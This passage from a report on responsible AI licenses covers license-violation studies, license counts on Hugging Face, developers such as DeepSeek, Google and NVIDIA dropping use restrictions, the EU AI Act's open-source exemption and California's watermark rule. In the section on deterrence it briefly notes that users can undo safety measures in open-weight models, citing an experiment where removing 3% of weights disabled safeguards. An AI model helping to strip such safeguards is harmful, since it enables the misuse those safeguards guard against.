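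The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. A compatibility table from the European Union flagged only 3.2% of the same links, which Jewitt and colleagues attribute to its lack of rules for machine learning licenses. Their own method identifies programs that load a model, which does not necessarily involve distributing it. A program that fetches the weights from Hugging Face leaves them under their original license, so its developer may not have removed any restrictions.

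Developers usually keep a model's license when they fine-tune it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared about 320,000 pairs of models, one derived from the other, and found that the license changed in 15% of them. The changes were usually from restrictive licenses to permissive or copyleft ones, and Stable Diffusion's license was among those developers tended to drop. The generic OpenRAIL label was an exception. When the study ordered licenses from those dropped to those adopted, OpenRAIL was closer to the adopted end than Apache 2.0. The study's explanation for the general pattern is that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, though some developers may not have read the license.

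Developers often fail to meet even the light requirements of permissive licenses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full license text. When a model did include the required text and copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. The audit did not cover RAILs, but they require more of developers than keeping a copyright notice. Missing license text is also a more serious problem for a RAIL, because a user who never saw the restrictions can deny having agreed to them.

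None of these studies measured whether use restrictions reduce misuse. That would require comparing how people used similar models under different licenses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) counted the models whose licenses had use restrictions and recorded which clauses developers chose, but had no data on how people used the models.

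### Deterrence, better drafting and detection

A license can influence people who are never taken to court. Mitchell argues that a credible threat deters those who read the terms, can be identified and have something to lose. Henderson and Lemley agree that a company may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win. In the example, these points apply much more to the company than to the customer, because the company has a reputation and a business to protect. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also close the customer's account.

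Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who test whether those measures work. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage this research while doing little to stop bad actors.

Mitchell thinks a stronger license is possible. It would clearly require users to agree to the restrictions, oblige companies to enforce them and report suspected violations, and let the original developer step in. It would also give victims the right to sue, which would help the neighbor most because the claim would no longer depend on a lab or company with little to gain from a lawsuit. But better drafting would not create a copyright in the weights or bind someone who had downloaded a copy without the license.

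Someone also has to notice the violation. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licenses, call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software that scans a project's code can find a restricted model in it, but may not reveal what the project does with the model. McDuff and colleagues propose public channels for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model after modification, and watermarks in its output. A watermark might help the neighbor show which model wrote the messages, but not who sent them, and the lab would still need a legal claim.

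McDuff and colleagues mention that developers could weaken a model's abilities in dangerous areas if tracking fails. Users can often undo such measures when a model's weights are open. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

### Statutes or closed models

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute applies to people who use a model whether or not they accepted a license, and the public has some say in what it prohibits. A person harassed with the help of a model may well already have a claim under harassment law, whatever the license says.

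The US Constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a private contract could prohibit both if courts would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley see this as an advantage of use restrictions, though they worry about a few large AI companies deciding what people may say.

If a developer considers a use too dangerous to leave to the courts, it can keep the model's weights private. In January 2024 OpenAI found that a political group was using its model for a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI enforced its usage policy by closing the chatbot developer's account.

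## What developers and governments have done since 2022

### Counts of models on Hugging Face

Researchers have several times counted the license labels on Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing AI models. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, 209 models had a RAIL license, about 1% of those with any license. McDuff and colleagues found 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 a year later, when RAIL licenses covered 24.0% of 174,163 licensed models and only Apache 2.0 was more common.

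In 2025 the RAIL share was half what it had been in January 2024. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models and reported RAIL licenses on 12.1% and open source licenses on 61.5%. These must be percentages of the almost 650,000 models with a license, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million. On that basis, about 79,000 models had a RAIL license, nearly twice as many as in January 2024. But the number of licensed models had almost quadrupled, so the paper's claim of "increasing adoption" is true of the number of RAIL-licensed models but not of their share.

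The two counts may not cover the same licenses. The earlier count listed 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 license separately, although that license also restricts use. The later paper treats any license with use restrictions as a RAIL, so its 12.1% may include models under Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licenses. Adding the Llama 2 models to the 2024 figure would raise it to 26% and make the fall in share slightly steeper. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) puts the Llama and Gemma licenses in a separate category, which would give a lower RAIL count.

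In May 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost 70% had no license, and more than two thirds of the rest had one approved by the Open Source Initiative. OpenRAIL was still the third most common license family, after Apache and MIT. RedMonk warns that some labels are wrong. For example, some developers put an Apache label on models they trained using Llama, though they had no right to license them that way.

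All these counts weight a hobbyist's modified image generator the same as a model that millions of people use. In January 2024, text-to-image models were the most likely to have a RAIL license, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. RAIL licenses ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. The license choices of a few large developers therefore matter more than the totals suggest.

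Major AI developers rarely use the standard RAIL licenses. For *open source ai discovery*, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, working with the Open Source Initiative, collected 2,028 models from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI, with data up to October 2025. Only three, all from Microsoft, had a license label containing "RAIL". Many more had the developer's own use restrictions, including 329 Google models under the Gemma license.

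### What users of the license generator chose

The RAIL Initiative's license generator, online since March 2024, lets users add up to 15 optional restrictions to 10 compulsory ones. By mid-May 2025 they had generated 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests.

The most popular type was ResearchRAIL, which rules out commercial use. Many users therefore wanted more control than an OpenRAIL gives. McDuff and colleagues also found that more than half of the licenses covered a model and nearly half covered source code, which BLOOM's license had left unrestricted. About half of the users customized the restrictions, adding the most restrictions for models and the fewest for source code.

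Bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most common. Bans on activities that risk death or injury were the least common. McDuff and colleagues suggest this may be because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. But some clauses are compulsory and appear in every license, so their frequency is not evidence of what users wanted.

Projects that used the license generator include a text-to-video model from AMD and a 3D model from the games company Roblox. The total is still tiny compared with the number of licensed models on Hugging Face, and some users may not have released anything under the license they made.

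### Developers that dropped use restrictions

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024 under its own license, which grants permissions in the same words as BLOOM's license and forbids many of the same uses. DeepSeek's license omits BLOOM's restrictions on medical advice and asylum procedures but adds a ban on military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license, which has no use restrictions. DeepSeek said in its Chinese-language announcement that it had modeled the earlier license on industry practice, but had found that nonstandard terms were harder for developers to understand.

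The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, also loosened the license on Dolma, a dataset for training language models. It replaced its ImpACT license, which restricts use, with ODC-By, which mainly requires attribution. McDuff and colleagues say this enabled Ai2 to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. Restrictions on a dataset can cause problems for anyone who trains a model on it.

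Google's license for earlier Gemma models required users to follow a separate prohibited use policy. In April 2026, the company released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

When version 1.1 of OpenMDW came out in May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open source projects, announced that NVIDIA would adopt it for future releases in four model families. OpenMDW is a permissive license that covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data in a single text. The Linux Foundation launched it in 2025 with the PyTorch Foundation. Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, said the license would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard".

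The change covers only some of NVIDIA's models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists OpenMDW-1.1 for the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra and every Nemotron 3.5 model, but the company did not relicense the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano and Super. NVIDIA's overview of its open models still lists the older licenses for Isaac GR00T, a robotics family that the company also promised to relicense.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA gave simplicity and consistency as their reasons. Neither reason depends on whether use restrictions prevent misuse. McDuff and colleagues suspect that developers are also uneasy about clauses that no court has tested. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the lawyer Richard Fontana said that Apache 2.0 suits model weights partly because it is "widely used and widely understood".

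Some developers with permissive licenses try to influence use in other ways. In the documentation for its Phi models, which it released under open source licenses, Microsoft asks users to obey the law and take particular care with high-risk uses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a stricter approach by the Swiss research project behind the Apertus language model. The project releases the weights under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from the official page must first accept an acceptable use policy, and the page records their acceptance.

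That record would help the project prove that a downloader had agreed to the policy. But Apache 2.0 doesn't require people who share the weights to make recipients agree to a separate policy, so someone who got the weights from a friend would not have accepted it.

### Developers that kept restrictions or added commercial limits

According to McDuff and colleagues, Stability AI moved from use restrictions to an open source license and then back to a RAIL. The company's Community License, introduced in July 2024, binds users to an acceptable use policy and requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to obtain a separate license.

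The revenue limit applies whether or not a use is harmful. A company with $2 million in revenue may need to pay to generate pictures of furniture that a smaller company may generate for free.

Meta's Llama licenses combine limits on harmful use with limits on commercial use. Anyone using Llama 3 under its license must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a license. Meta did not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

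xAI's license for Grok 2 ties the two together differently. Research use is free, and businesses may use the model only if they follow the company's acceptable use policy. The license also forbids using the model or its output to train other general-purpose models. This protects xAI from competitors, even though it sits beside rules against harming people.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has added commercial terms to its licenses. Its Kimi K2 license of July 2025 was the MIT license with one extra condition, which required very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". The license for Kimi K3, released a year later, kept the naming rule and added a condition for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement before it can use K3 commercially. The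 license's only limit on harmful use is that users must obey the law.

The new condition is aimed at companies that sell other developers' models. Willison (2026) noted that on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. Developers of open models have reason to worry about this, because such models account for 20% of AI usage but only 4% of revenue, according to a Mozilla report cited by the Open Source Initiative.

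The main releases compare as follows:

| Release | License | Limits on harmful use | Limits on commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Meta's own | Acceptable use policy | Separate license above 700 million monthly users |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | MIT | None | None |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | A short policy asks users to obey the law | None |
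| Gemma 4 (Google, April 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, June 2026) | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Moonshot's own | Users must obey the law | Separate agreement for large hosting businesses; large products must display the name |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | Meta's own | None mentioned in the announcement | "Limited commercial terms" |

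Some of Alibaba's other Qwen models have a more restrictive license, which requires companies to ask for permission if their product has more than 100 million monthly users. Toscano found that several companies likewise used custom licenses for their largest models and standard open source licenses for smaller or older ones.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the license allows "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay. Its discussion of misuse emphasizes the extra safety training Meta gave the model because it was releasing the weights.

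### Downing's forecast

In 2023 Downing predicted that the best models would not carry RAIL licenses. Whether this was true for the next year and a half depends on what counts as a RAIL. Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek V3 were among the leading open-weight models of their time, and all three had use restrictions. Under the broad definition that McDuff and colleagues used in 2025, the prediction was wrong for this period. But none of the three models used one of the RAIL Initiative's standard licenses.

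By late 2026, DeepSeek and Google had dropped their lists of forbidden uses, and Moonshot and NVIDIA had released their largest models without such a list. Half of the ten most-used open models in Mozilla's 2026 report had licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative. Several developers, however, limit competitors instead of harmful uses, so the change doesn't show that developers have accepted the Initiative's view of openness.

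### A standard for responsible licenses

Supporters of RAIL licenses have tried to make them more uniform. The engineering association IEEE has published a standard for responsible AI licensing, IEEE 2840. McDuff and colleagues hope it will lead developers to use more consistent wording, which would make the licenses easier to find and compare.

McDuff and colleagues compared the wording of the main licenses and found that most already shared at least 10% of their two-word sequences with another license. BigScience, Meta and Google all restricted harassment, but BigScience used one short line while Meta and Google named particular forms of it. A common standard could remove such differences, but it would give developers like DeepSeek, which wanted a license that programmers already knew, little reason to return to use restrictions.

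### The European Union's exemption

Whether a license counts as open source affects a developer's obligations under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act exempts models from this requirement if their license is free and open source, letting people access, use, modify and distribute them, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Apertus project, for instance, published a summary that follows the European Commission's template.

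The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) observed that the exemption therefore does not cover frontier models. A developer of such a model could not regain the exemption by changing the license.

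The Act does not specify how much a license may restrict use, and the Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. A license does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, bans redistribution, limits the number of users, or requires a separate license for certain commercial uses. But developers may include specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

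Llama's limit of 700 million users fails this test, as does Kimi K3's requirement that large hosting businesses sign a separate agreement. BLOOM's license has no such commercial limits. The Commission could well accept the license's ban on supplying information for asylum decisions, because those decisions affect fundamental rights. The ban on medical advice is harder to defend as a reasonable safety term, because it applies even when the advice does no harm.

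The Commission and the Open Source Initiative both reject license limits based on company size, but only the Commission makes an exception for safety restrictions. A carefully drafted OpenRAIL might therefore qualify as open source under the AI Act while failing the Open Source Definition. However, the Commission's guidelines only interpret the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

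Some public bodies favor use restrictions. PEReN, a French government center that provides expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage", according to McDuff and colleagues. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly argues that RAIL licenses serve the public interest by prohibiting surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Neither position requires developers to use such a license.

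### California's 96-hour rule

California is the exception, because its AI Transparency Act makes one license term compulsory. Developers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden information in the output that identifies it as AI-generated. A developer that licenses such a system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep this function working.

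A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The act was due to take effect in January 2026, but an October 2025 amendment postponed it to August 2, 2026.

A developer can ignore a breach of a RAIL, but the California act requires it to respond or face a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can also go to court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its license, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether the developer owns a copyright in the weights or wants to pay for a lawsuit.

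The rule fits hosted systems better than downloadable ones, because the developer of a hosted system can close an account. BLOOM's license and Apache 2.0 both grant an "irrevocable" copyright license, and a developer that uses such terms for an image generator may be unable to revoke the license as the act requires. Even with a revocable license, the developer would first have to find out what the licensee had done, and it could not delete the licensee's copy.

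The 2025 amendment partly addresses this by adding duties for websites that host models. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that fails to embed the required information. A site like Hugging Face would have to remove a modified image generator once it knew that someone had disabled this feature, regardless of what the license allowed.
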